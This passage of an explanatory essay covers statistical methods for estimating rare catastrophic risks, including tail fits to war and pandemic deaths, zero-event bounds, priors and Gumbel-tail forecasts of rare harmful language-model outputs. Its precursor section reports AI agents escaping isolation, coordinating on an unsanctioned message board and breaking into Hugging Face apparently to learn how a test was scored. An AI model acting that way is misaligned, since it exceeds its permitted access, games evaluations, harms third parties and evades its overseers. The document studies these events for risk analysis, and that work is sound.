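The estimate of ξ for pandemic deaths is 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 2.64, which puts the tail exponent α between about 0.4 and 1.7. Because that range includes values above 1, the estimate is less clear than Taleb's description of the exponent as "patently lower than 1". Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data might make the mean finite, but add that the variance would remain infinite. The interval is narrowly consistent with this, since the variance is finite only if α exceeds 2.

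They support their estimate by randomly changing every death toll by up to 20% and re-estimating ξ, ten thousand times. The estimates never fell below 1, and their standard deviation was only 0.10. This shows that errors of that size in the recorded tolls would matter little, but it doesn't address sampling error, which the standard error of 0.52 measures.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a lognormal distribution, cut off below 1,000 deaths, also fits the same 72 epidemics. He then drew 72 artificial epidemics from this distribution and repeated the graphs that Cirillo and Taleb had offered as signs of an infinite mean. The artificial epidemics produced the same patterns, although every moment of a lognormal is finite. A power law fit about as well as the lognormal only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths. As Corral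 raised the threshold, the power law's fitted α also kept rising instead of settling, which is what lognormal data would produce.

Putting the published fits into their formulas gives very different chances that an epidemic on such a list kills more than a billion people:

| Curve | Chance of more than a billion deaths |
|---|---|
| Generalised Pareto, ξ = 1.62 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 1 in 250 |
| The same, ξ = 0.60 | 1 in 90,000 |
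| The same, ξ = 2.64 | 1 in 54 |
| Lognormal (Corral) | 1 in 400 |
| Power law above 33,000 deaths, α = 0.344 (Corral) | 1 in 58 |

The second and third rows keep σ at its published value. A proper refit would also change σ and narrow the range somewhat. Even so, sampling error in ξ matters far more here than the choice between a lognormal and a power law, because Corral's lognormal is so wide that it behaves much like a power law up to a billion deaths.

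Every row also depends on the assumption that the 72 epidemics are a fair sample of an unchanging risk. In *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, Manheim (2018) disputes similar reasoning in earlier analyses, which had concluded that enormous natural pandemics must be rare because almost none had occurred. He argues that these analyses ignored selection bias in the historical data and changes in the underlying risk, and concludes that the probability of a very large pandemic is more uncertain than the record suggests.

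Cirillo and Taleb's list illustrates both problems. Of the 25 epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths, 19 began after 1500, or about one every 27 years. The other six are spread over the preceding 1,900 years, or about one every 320 years. Chroniclers may have failed to record most large epidemics before 1500, or their records may not have survived. Larger populations and more trade may also have made large epidemics more common. An estimate of the annual risk changes about twelvefold depending on which period the analyst uses, and fitting a distribution to the sizes of the epidemics does not help her choose.

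The list was also soon out of date. It records 133,500 deaths from COVID-19, the toll in April 2020, which put the pandemic below the threshold used for the fit, but COVID-19 has since killed millions.

### Adding a ceiling on the death toll

Cirillo and Taleb adapt the method to the limit that the world's population sets on any death toll. They call the smallest relevant toll L and the population H, and replace each toll Y with

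Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

The transformation barely changes tolls far below H. With a population of 7.2 billion, a war that kills 73 million people has a Z of about 73.4 million. But a toll of 4 billion becomes about 5.8 billion, and Z grows without limit as Y approaches H, so Cirillo and Taleb can fit a fat tail to Z without contradiction. They then convert the result back into deaths and obtain a finite mean, which they call the shadow mean.

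For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, rescaled to the 2015 population, the shadow mean is about 37 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of about 18 million. Raising the assumed population, which is the ceiling on deaths, from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the shadow mean only to about 40 million, so the exact ceiling matters little.

For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, they report a shadow mean of 20.1 million and a recorded average of 13.9 million. This comparison appears to contain an error, because their published ξ and σ imply a mean of about 57 million above that threshold. The 20.1 million figure results only when σ is rescaled to describe all 72 epidemics, whose recorded average is 4.9 million. On that reading, the record understates the mean by a factor of four rather than one and a half.

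Either way, the shadow mean depends on events nobody has observed. Almost nine-tenths of the 57 million comes from epidemics deadlier than the Black Death. The ceiling makes the mean finite, but the analyst still has to assume that the fitted curve holds from about 140 million deaths up to several billion. As with the civil wars, the process can change as events grow, and an epidemic that had killed a billion people would change how everyone else behaved.

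### Borrowing a tail for AI

Analysts have no comparable record for AI. Databases of AI incidents rely heavily on press reports and cover only a few years. Most entries involve no deaths, and neither do the ten unsanctioned runs that AISI counted. Such a record might include a few dozen deaths, but it is unlikely to include the hundreds of deadly events needed for a useful estimate of the tail.

Press coverage can also distort the shape of the tail. Suppose the chance of an incident reaching the database rises with the 0.3 power of its death toll, so that an incident a thousand times deadlier is about eight times as likely to appear. The recorded incidents would then have a tail index 0.3 lower than the true one. A true index of 1.25 would look like 0.95, which would make a finite mean look infinite. The distortion disappears above the death toll at which journalists report every incident,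 but an analyst who uses only incidents above that level may have almost none left.

More incidents would not solve the deepest problem, which is that estimating the probability of extinction requires extrapolating far beyond the recorded events. The pseudonymous blogger titotal illustrates this with terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers had fitted a power law to more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. Extrapolating it to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of 3 in a billion for the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking that number seriously, because the trend held over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more. If the fitted line curved slightly downward, the probability would be at least a thousand times smaller. The fitted exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and a change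 of that size alters the probability by a factor of about 30 billion across seven orders of magnitude.

For AI, titotal expects the same exercise to give a very low probability of extinction, but expects that estimate to describe present technology rather than the future systems that worry people. The second point is stronger than the first, because a short record could equally well give a high probability. A handful of deadly incidents is compatible with almost any tail index. But even a perfect fit to the incidents of the past few years would describe only the systems that caused them. Nearly two centuries of data on wars were not enough to show whether the risk of war had changed, and AI systems change far faster than relations between states do.

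One response is to borrow the distribution from something better documented. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes this for businesses that put AI into an existing process, such as a warehouse that replaces ordinary picking robots with AI-driven ones. The older robots have a known distribution of picking times, F_old, which serves as a "lookalike" for the new ones. Perrier then adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

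F_AI = (1 − ε) × F_old + ε × F_extreme.

F_extreme is a fat-tailed distribution, such as the generalised Pareto. Experts choose ε and ξ by judgement, and the business revises them as it collects its own data.

This is a sensible way to begin in a warehouse, where robots make so many picks that even if only one in a thousand goes badly wrong, 20,000 picks will provide about 20 bad failures. We can't wait for 20 catastrophes, and until failures occur, the estimate of the far tail depends almost entirely on the experts' assumptions. For example, with ε at one in a thousand, the chance that a pick causes a loss of more than a thousand times F_extreme's scale is about 4 in a billion if the experts choose a ξ of 0.5, and about one in a million if they choose 1. Tests of AI systems can supply far more observations than history does, but they measure a system's outputs, not deaths.

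An analyst who borrows a rate for a catastrophe must also choose a reference class, the set of past cases the rate comes from. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives an extrapolation from biological and chemical attacks, which it calls "naive", with a tail index of 0.5. At one attack a year, the chance of an attack that kills more than 5 billion people is about 14 in a million a year. If a tenth of such attacks led to extinction, the risk of extinction would be about 70 in a million over 50 years. This is more than 20,000 times the 3 in a billion from terrorist attacks in general, although both are extrapolations from terrorism. The estimate is also very sensitive to the tail index, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would make the risk about nine times smaller.

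Tail indices taken from wars and epidemics also give very different AI estimates. In the earlier invented example of two deadly AI events a year, Clauset's α of 0.53 for wars between states gives a chance of about 4% that at least one event kills a million people within ten years. Cirillo and Taleb's α of 0.67 for armed conflicts of all kinds gives about 0.9%. The 95% interval for the epidemic α gives a range from one in ten million to 23%. Malicious software that copies itself may resemble an epidemic more than a war, which would be a reason to prefer the wide epidemic range.

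## What can be inferred when no catastrophe has happened

Tail indices estimated from wars and epidemics describe other hazards. There is no comparable data for AI, because no AI catastrophe has killed a million people. The absence of such a catastrophe is still some evidence against very high risks. If the risk had been 50% a year, the chance of ten years without one would have been about one in a thousand. But ten such years would be unsurprising at either 1% or 0.01% a year, so they do little to distinguish those two risks.

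### Ten quiet years

Treat each of the last ten years as a trial with the same unknown probability p of a catastrophe. The observed share of years with a catastrophe is 0 out of 10. The usual interval for an observed share s, based on the normal approximation, is

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

When s is 0, the square root is also 0, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, this interval would mean that ten years without a catastrophe prove that one is impossible. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that this interval is erratic even in cases that textbooks describe as safe. For small samples, they recommend either the Wilson interval or one based on the Jeffreys prior (described below). The Wilson interval for 0 out of 10 runs from 0 to about 28%.

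An exact upper bound is easy to derive. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After ten years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is 25.9%. At any higher yearly risk, a decade without a catastrophe would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that an analyst can also choose other confidence levels. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99% bound of 37%, and using 0.5 gives a 50% bound of 6.7%.

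Doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability p is about 3/n. The exact bound solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 100 trials, the rule gives 3%, while the exact bound is 2.95%. With ten trials, it gives 30%, which is too rough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule only for samples of more than 30.

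After ten years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk is 25.9%. At that risk, the next ten years would have only a 5% chance of passing without a catastrophe, so the bound does not rule out a 95% chance of at least one.

### What the prior contributes

The bound shows which risks are hard to reconcile with the record. An analyst who wants a single probability for next year also needs a prior. Pierre-Simon Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k events in n trials, his rule puts the probability of an event in the next trial at (k + 1)/(n + 2). After ten years without a catastrophe, that is 1/12, or about 8.3%. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1. It puts the probability at (k + ½)/(n + 1), which for the same ten years is 0.5/11, or about 4.5%.

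Both priors belong to the beta family, which has two parameters, a and b. The general formula is

probability of an event in the next trial = (a + k)/(a + b + n).

Using a Beta(a, b) prior is like having already seen a events in a + b trials. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary catastrophe in two years, and the Jeffreys prior adds half a catastrophe in one year. Before any data, both priors give a 50% chance of a catastrophe in the first year, even though statisticians call them noninformative. Few people would have accepted that figure for AI ten years ago.

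The table also includes two analysts with stronger prior opinions. One starts as if she had seen one catastrophe in 10 years, and the other as if she had seen one in 1,000 years.

| Prior | Yearly risk before the record | Risk next year, after ten quiet years | Risk over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 50% | 8.3% | 48% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 4.5% | 29% |
| One catastrophe in 10 years | 10% | 5.0% | 34% |
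| One catastrophe in 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.099% | 1.0% |

The analyst who started with an estimate of 0.1% a year has barely changed it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the yearly risk is 0.1% and 99.9% if it is 0.01%, so the record gives her almost no reason to prefer one estimate to the other. Such a record is strong evidence only against high risks. Below about 1% a year, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

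Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that when an event has not yet been observed, an analyst should use a prior that reflects what she knows. In their example, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent for X-rays without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But doctors know that the old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. Using a prior centred on that figure, Winkler and his colleagues put the chance that the next patient reacts at 0.022%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.11%.

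They also warn that a bound that looks cautious can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Using the rule-of-three upper bound as the false-positive rate in Bayes' rule gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their own prior, chosen after consulting medical experts, gave 5.3%. The bound overstated the false-positive rate, which made the disorder look about a third as likely as it was on their best estimate.

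The advice to use an informative prior is sound for the contrast agent because the agent has a close predecessor with a known rate. AI has no such predecessor, so an informative prior for AI catastrophe has to come from judgement or from a looser comparison.

### What counts as a trial

The choice of ten years was arbitrary. Counting from 1956, when researchers first met under the name "artificial intelligence" at a Dartmouth College workshop, gives 70 years without a catastrophe. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 1.4% for next year, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.7%. But hardly any of those years involved a system that could have killed a million people, so most of the added years provide no useful evidence.

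Counting the same decade in months instead of years makes little difference. After 120 months without a catastrophe, a uniform prior on the monthly risk gives a 9.0% chance of one within the next twelve months, compared with 8.3% when counting in years.

The choice of unit matters much more when the number of units per year is growing. Suppose that developers released 100 powerful models in the past ten years and will release 50 next year (both numbers are invented). Under a uniform prior, if n trials have passed without a catastrophe, the chance that the next m will too is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the next 50 models this is 101/151, so the chance of a catastrophe next year is 33%, four times the answer from counting years. If the analyst counts hours of use instead, and people use AI as much next year as in all previous years combined, the chance is about 50%.

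None of these units is obviously correct. Counting models makes sense if the danger comes from a flaw that a new model either has or lacks, but counting hours of use makes more sense if any model might fail in certain circumstances.

### Testing software that never fails

Engineers faced this problem with flight-control software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

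Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem, because the bugs that are easiest to find are removed first. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, fitted a trend to a program's failure rates as its programmers removed each bug. According to the trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach the same conclusion with Bayes' rule. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer with no prior view of its failure rate should put the probability that it runs for another t hours at

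t₀/(t₀ + t).

An observer who has watched a program run for some time without failure should give even odds that it will last as long again. She would need to watch it for a billion hours without failure before giving even odds to a billion more. Less testing would be enough only if she already had strong grounds for trusting the program.

A million copies of an AI product running continuously would complete 10 billion hours in about 14 months. Those hours are good evidence about failures that one copy can cause by itself in ordinary use. They are much weaker evidence about a catastrophe that requires many copies to act together, or that begins with an event all the copies encounter on the same day, because a million copies may provide only one trial of that kind of failure.

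### Making the prior as unfavourable as the evidence allows

A complete prior contains far more detail than anyone can justify. An engineer may be able to defend "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target", but not the exact shape of the prior on either side of that target. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the engineer states only the part she can defend. Infinitely many priors are consistent with her statement, and the method searches all of them for the one that gives the least reassuring answer.

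Suppose that she has confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below a target ε, and wants to show that it is below some less demanding level p. If no failures occur, the least reassuring prior puts probability θ exactly on ε and the rest just above p. After n trials without a failure,

odds that the rate is below p = θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))^n.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, a classical test needs 275 million miles without a fatality, as the rule of three implies. An engineer who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. No matter how long the car goes without a fatality,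 neither engineer can use that record to justify a claim that it is more than a hundred times safer.

By the same formula, a decade without an AI catastrophe adds little confidence that the risk is low. An analyst might be 50% confident that the risk is at most 0.1% a year and want to show that it is below 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would raise her guaranteed confidence that it is below 1% from 50% to 52%. Reaching 95% would take about 325 years without one.

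*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that as an analyst adds beliefs she can defend, fewer priors fit them, and the method's worst case approaches the answer that ordinary Bayesian inference would give with a single complete prior. A large gap between the two answers therefore means that the ordinary estimate depends heavily on details of the prior that she has not justified.

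### When the next trial is unlike the last

The calculations so far assume that next year's risk equals last year's. That assumption may fail badly if AI systems are becoming more capable. If the risk instead doubles every year, next year carries roughly as much risk as the previous ten years combined. With the same ten-year record, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe next year then rises from 26% to 95%.

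More capable systems could also lower the risk, if developers use them to find flaws or improve safeguards. We can't tell from a record without catastrophes whether greater capability raises or lowers the risk overall.

Zhao and colleagues examine a milder version of this problem, in which a manufacturer updates a car that has already driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the manufacturer is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, all the old miles count and the new version needs no further testing. If the manufacturer is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, well over twice what the original needed.

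More testing of the old version can even weaken the case for the new one. An exceptionally long clean record suggests that the old car was nearly perfect, and the worst-case prior then concentrates on the possibility that the update made it less safe. The result is extreme because the method always assumes the worst case that the engineer has left open, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on her confidence that the two versions are similar. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that software engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

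One practical response is to expand use in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a policy that limits early exposure to self-driving cars and expands it as safe miles support stronger predictions. Staged expansion works when an early failure would be small enough to survive and learn from. It offers less protection against a danger that appears only once a system is in use everywhere, or only in the next model.

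### Reference classes for AI

If AI's own record is too short, an analyst can look at reference classes, which are groups of older events that resemble the arrival of advanced AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with superhuman general abilities. He looked at how often the events in each class had led to extinction or something comparable, and used the results to set priors for human extinction over 50 years.

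| Reference class | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| AI incidents so far, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
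| Species facing a newly intelligent or invasive species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Even when Freitas-Groff combines the classes using fixed weights, the result depends on the kind of average. The arithmetic mean is about 4%, while the geometric mean, which small values influence much more, is about 0.03%.

The row for inventions uses the Jeffreys prior because no invention has wiped out humanity. With n past threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is 1/(2 + 2n). The 6.3% comes from counting about seven threatening inventions, and the 0.6% from about 81. Freitas-Groff says the definition of a threatening invention is subjective and the estimates depend heavily on the prior. He suggests treating them as something like an upper bound, because they ignore everything else people know about human survival.

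The row for species is based on real extinctions, but the rate varies by a factor of 450 depending on which species' arrivals the analyst counts. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, so the rate is 50% if humans are the only relevant case. Freitas-Groff also divides this rate by the eight living species of great ape, reasoning that the other seven are intelligent too and have caused no known extinctions, which gives 6%. Dividing by 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

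Critics of the method call this "reference class tennis", because each side picks the comparison that suits it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that no suitable reference class for AI extinction exists. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that knowing which comparison a person must accept to reach a high or low number is useful. That defence is reasonable, because someone who expects AI to treat humans as humans treated mammoths has a reason for a high estimate, and others can dispute the comparison directly. But his overall range for extinction by 2070, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, is a spread of expert judgement that comes from one person.

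### Records that only survivors can read

A clean record is even harder to interpret when the catastrophe is human extinction. Nobody would survive to record it, so observers in a dangerous world and observers in a safe one will both find that it has never happened.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the historical record misleading about hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Suppose that a certain event had a probability P of striking our ancestors and, if it struck, a probability Q of wiping them out. Among the possible histories that lead to living observers, the share that includes the event is

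P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ).

If an event has a 50% chance of happening (P) and a 90% chance of leaving no observers when it does (Q), only 9% of the histories that still have observers include the event. Observers who estimated its probability from the frequency in their own past would therefore think it five and a half times rarer than it is. The deadlier the event, the larger the share of its occurrences that is missing from observers' histories. This missing part is called the "anthropic shadow".

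The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He denies that the unobservable histories create a bias like ordinary survivorship bias, which arises, for example, when an investor judges a strategy only by the funds that are still trading.

A little algebra shows where the two sides part. Let an event strike with probability p in each of n periods, and let it kill everyone with a known probability q when it does. The probability that humanity survives and has k such events in its past is proportional to

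p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × (1 − q)^k.

The last factor doesn't contain p, so the value of p that best fits the record is the observed frequency, k/n, with no correction. Survivors' histories are missing events, which makes p look too low, but survival is also more likely when p is low, and that evidence exactly offsets the distortion. The analyst needs a correction only if she divides the likelihood by the probability of survival, (1 − pq)^n, which treats survival as guaranteed and therefore uninformative about p.

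In everyday cases, survival is clearly evidence about risk. Suppose a skydiver picks one of two parachutes at random, knowing that one model fails one time in six and the other five times in six. If she lands safely, she should conclude that she is five times as likely to have picked the better model as the worse one, even though she could not have lived to observe a failure. A defender of the anthropic shadow can answer that the skydiver existed before she jumped, whereas no humans existed when it was uncertain whether humanity's ancestors would survive. Philosophers still disagree about whether that difference matters.

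Survivorship bias matters less for AI. People were alive before anyone built a powerful AI system, so their survival since then is some evidence against a high risk of extinction from AI. For a catastrophe that kills a million people, the bias almost vanishes, because more than 99.9% of the world's population would survive to record it.

Humanity's long survival gives a useful bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bases its estimate on the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. At one in 87,000, it would be about 10%. The paper concludes that the yearly risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000.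 The longer record of the genus *Homo* puts it probably below one in 870,000, or about 0.01% a century.

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors also consider whether survivorship could have biased these bounds, and they judge a serious bias unlikely. Survivorship would bias the bounds if a species needed about 200,000 years before any of its members could ask about its extinction risk, because then every species that asked would have a long record, however dangerous its world. If members could ask much earlier, a high extinction rate would leave most askers with short records, so our long record would still be evidence of safety. The bounds also agree with the extinction rates of other mammals and the typical lifespans of other human-like species.

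This reassurance does not extend to AI. The bound covers dangers that were present throughout those 200,000 years, and the paper states that the bound gives no similar guarantee about risks our ancestors did not face.

### Learning from near misses

Where catastrophes are absent, smaller failures may not be. Accident precursor analysis uses events that could have become a disaster but stopped short. For each one, the analyst estimates the probability that it would have continued to a disaster, given what had already gone wrong. If k precursors occurred in T years, and these conditional probabilities are c₁ to c_k, the estimated rate of disasters is

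(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k)/T.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme of this kind since 1979. It counts an event as a precursor if it left at least a one-in-a-million chance of damage to the reactor's core. If 1,000 years of reactor operation included no meltdowns but 20 precursors, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a meltdown, the estimated rate would be one meltdown per 50,000 reactor-years. The rule of three, applied to the absence of meltdowns alone, would give only an upper bound of about one per 333 reactor-years.

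The extra precision comes from the conditional probabilities. Nuclear engineers know which pumps and valves stand between a given fault and a meltdown, and they know from tests and maintenance records how often each one fails. They can multiply these failure probabilities to estimate how likely the fault is to lead to a meltdown. The estimate can still be wrong, especially when a single cause, such as a flood, disables several safeguards together.

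Some recent AI incidents are serious candidates for precursors to a catastrophe. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

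Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and then moved to contain them. Both the agents' isolation and the target's defences had failed.

To use the incident as a precursor of a catastrophe with a million deaths, an analyst would need the probability that a similar breakout continues to that point. At a minimum, she would have to estimate three things:

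| Conditional probability | What the incident offers | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped agents pursue an aim that would lead to mass deaths | METR's judgement of the motive in one case | How often other agents, tasks or users would produce such an aim |
| Agents with such an aim gain the means to kill a million people | Proof that agents could break into one technology company | Whether they could gain control of anything that deadly, and keep it |
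| Nobody stops them in time | A delay of about a week before OpenAI identified its agents | How fast the harm would unfold, and how agents would behave if they were trying to hide |

If the analyst can say only that each of the three probabilities lies between 1% and 50%, their product lies between one in a million and one in eight. Narrowing that range would require evidence from outside the incident.

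The rate of precursors is uncertain too. Because the 700 agents coordinated their attack, they count as one event. If an analyst counts one such event in a year, the exact 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from 0.025 to 5.6. She would also have to decide whether to include the ten unsanctioned runs that AISI counted in the same month, and whether companies have had similar incidents that they missed or never published. Any repairs by OpenAI will lower the rate by an unknown amount, while more capable agents may raise it.

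People can also draw opposite lessons from the same near miss, depending on whether they focus on the agents' escape and attack on a real company or on their eventual containment without a catastrophe. Precursor analysis uses both facts. The escape and attack add an event to the sum, and the lack of a catastrophe keeps that event's conditional probability below 1. That probability depends mainly on the first two rows of the table. Companies could measure parts of the third row in drills, by releasing harmless agents into a closed network and timing how long staff take to notice them.

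## Forecasting rare failures of AI systems from tests

Developers can test an AI system thousands of times before they release it. But Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a released model may then process billions of queries a day. Suppose that a model fails on one query in a million, and that failures are independent. Over a million queries, the expected number of failures is one, and the chance of at least one is

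1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

If an AI system fails on average once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has only about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. If the test finds none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million queries.

This calculation treats all queries as equally risky, but the risk may come almost entirely from a few of them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request only when given one kind of query, which makes up one query in a hundred million. A test of a million queries would probably include none of that kind, while ten billion queries from users would include about a hundred. To forecast failures after release, a developer therefore needs to know how the risk varies from query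 to query.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model chooses its output partly at random, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the same query submitted 1,000 times can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a specified behaviour its elicitation probability. This probability distinguishes a query that almost never produces the behaviour from one that often does, which a single answer cannot do. Researchers can estimate it by submitting the same query many times. If the behaviour is one exact output, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model gives to each token in that output.

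Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. It serves as a forecast for the riskiest of n queries. A test of 1,000 queries gives a fair estimate of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000), but Q(1,000,000) lies far outside the data. To extrapolate that far, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

With natural logarithms, a p of one in a trillion gives a score of −3.32, one in a million gives −2.63, and 50% gives 0.37. The conversion maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so the extrapolation cannot produce a probability above 1.

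They then take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate the survival function S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ, at each of them. In a test of 1,000 queries, this share is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 2/1,000 for the next. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast score for the riskiest of n queries, −(log n + b)/a, which they convert back into a probability.

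Because the line is straight, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. This table gives an invented example. Its first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the rest are extrapolated from the line.

| Number of queries (n) | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
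| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | 1.1 | 1 in 12 |

The forecast for a billion queries includes one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 12 attempts, although no query in the test comes close to that rate. The forecast is also sensitive to small changes in the test. If the first row had been 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100 million, the forecast for a million queries would be about 18 times lower.

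Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the three shapes that extreme value theory allows for the distribution of the highest value in a large sample. This amounts to setting the shape ξ of the generalised Pareto distribution to 0, on the scale of the scores, instead of estimating it. They support this choice by analogy with how a language model's errors shrink with longer training, which makes the shape plausible but doesn't prove it.

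### How accurate the forecasts were

Nobody can run a billion queries in a test to check a forecast, so Jones and colleagues checked forecasts on a smaller scale. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among another 10,000 to 90,000. They also forecast the share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability, and the chance of at least one harmful output if each query is asked once. For comparison, they fitted a lognormal distribution to the negative log of the elicitation probability for every query in the test, which gives typical queries as much influence on the fit as risky ones.

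| | Gumbel-tail method | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error for the riskiest query, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts for the riskiest query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Mean error for the share of risky queries, in orders of magnitude | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Mean error for the chance of at least one harmful output, in orders of magnitude | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. Still, the Gumbel-tail forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For the average error to be 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by an average of at least 3.4, or a factor of more than 2,000. So the method usually works well but sometimes fails badly, and the developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will fail.

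Many of the large misses probably matter little in practice. The behaviour in these tests was one exact output, which is usually very improbable, and the average error in the probability was below 0.02. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test that counted any answer containing a key piece of the information. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and about three-quarters of the time they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query's probability would exceed 50%.

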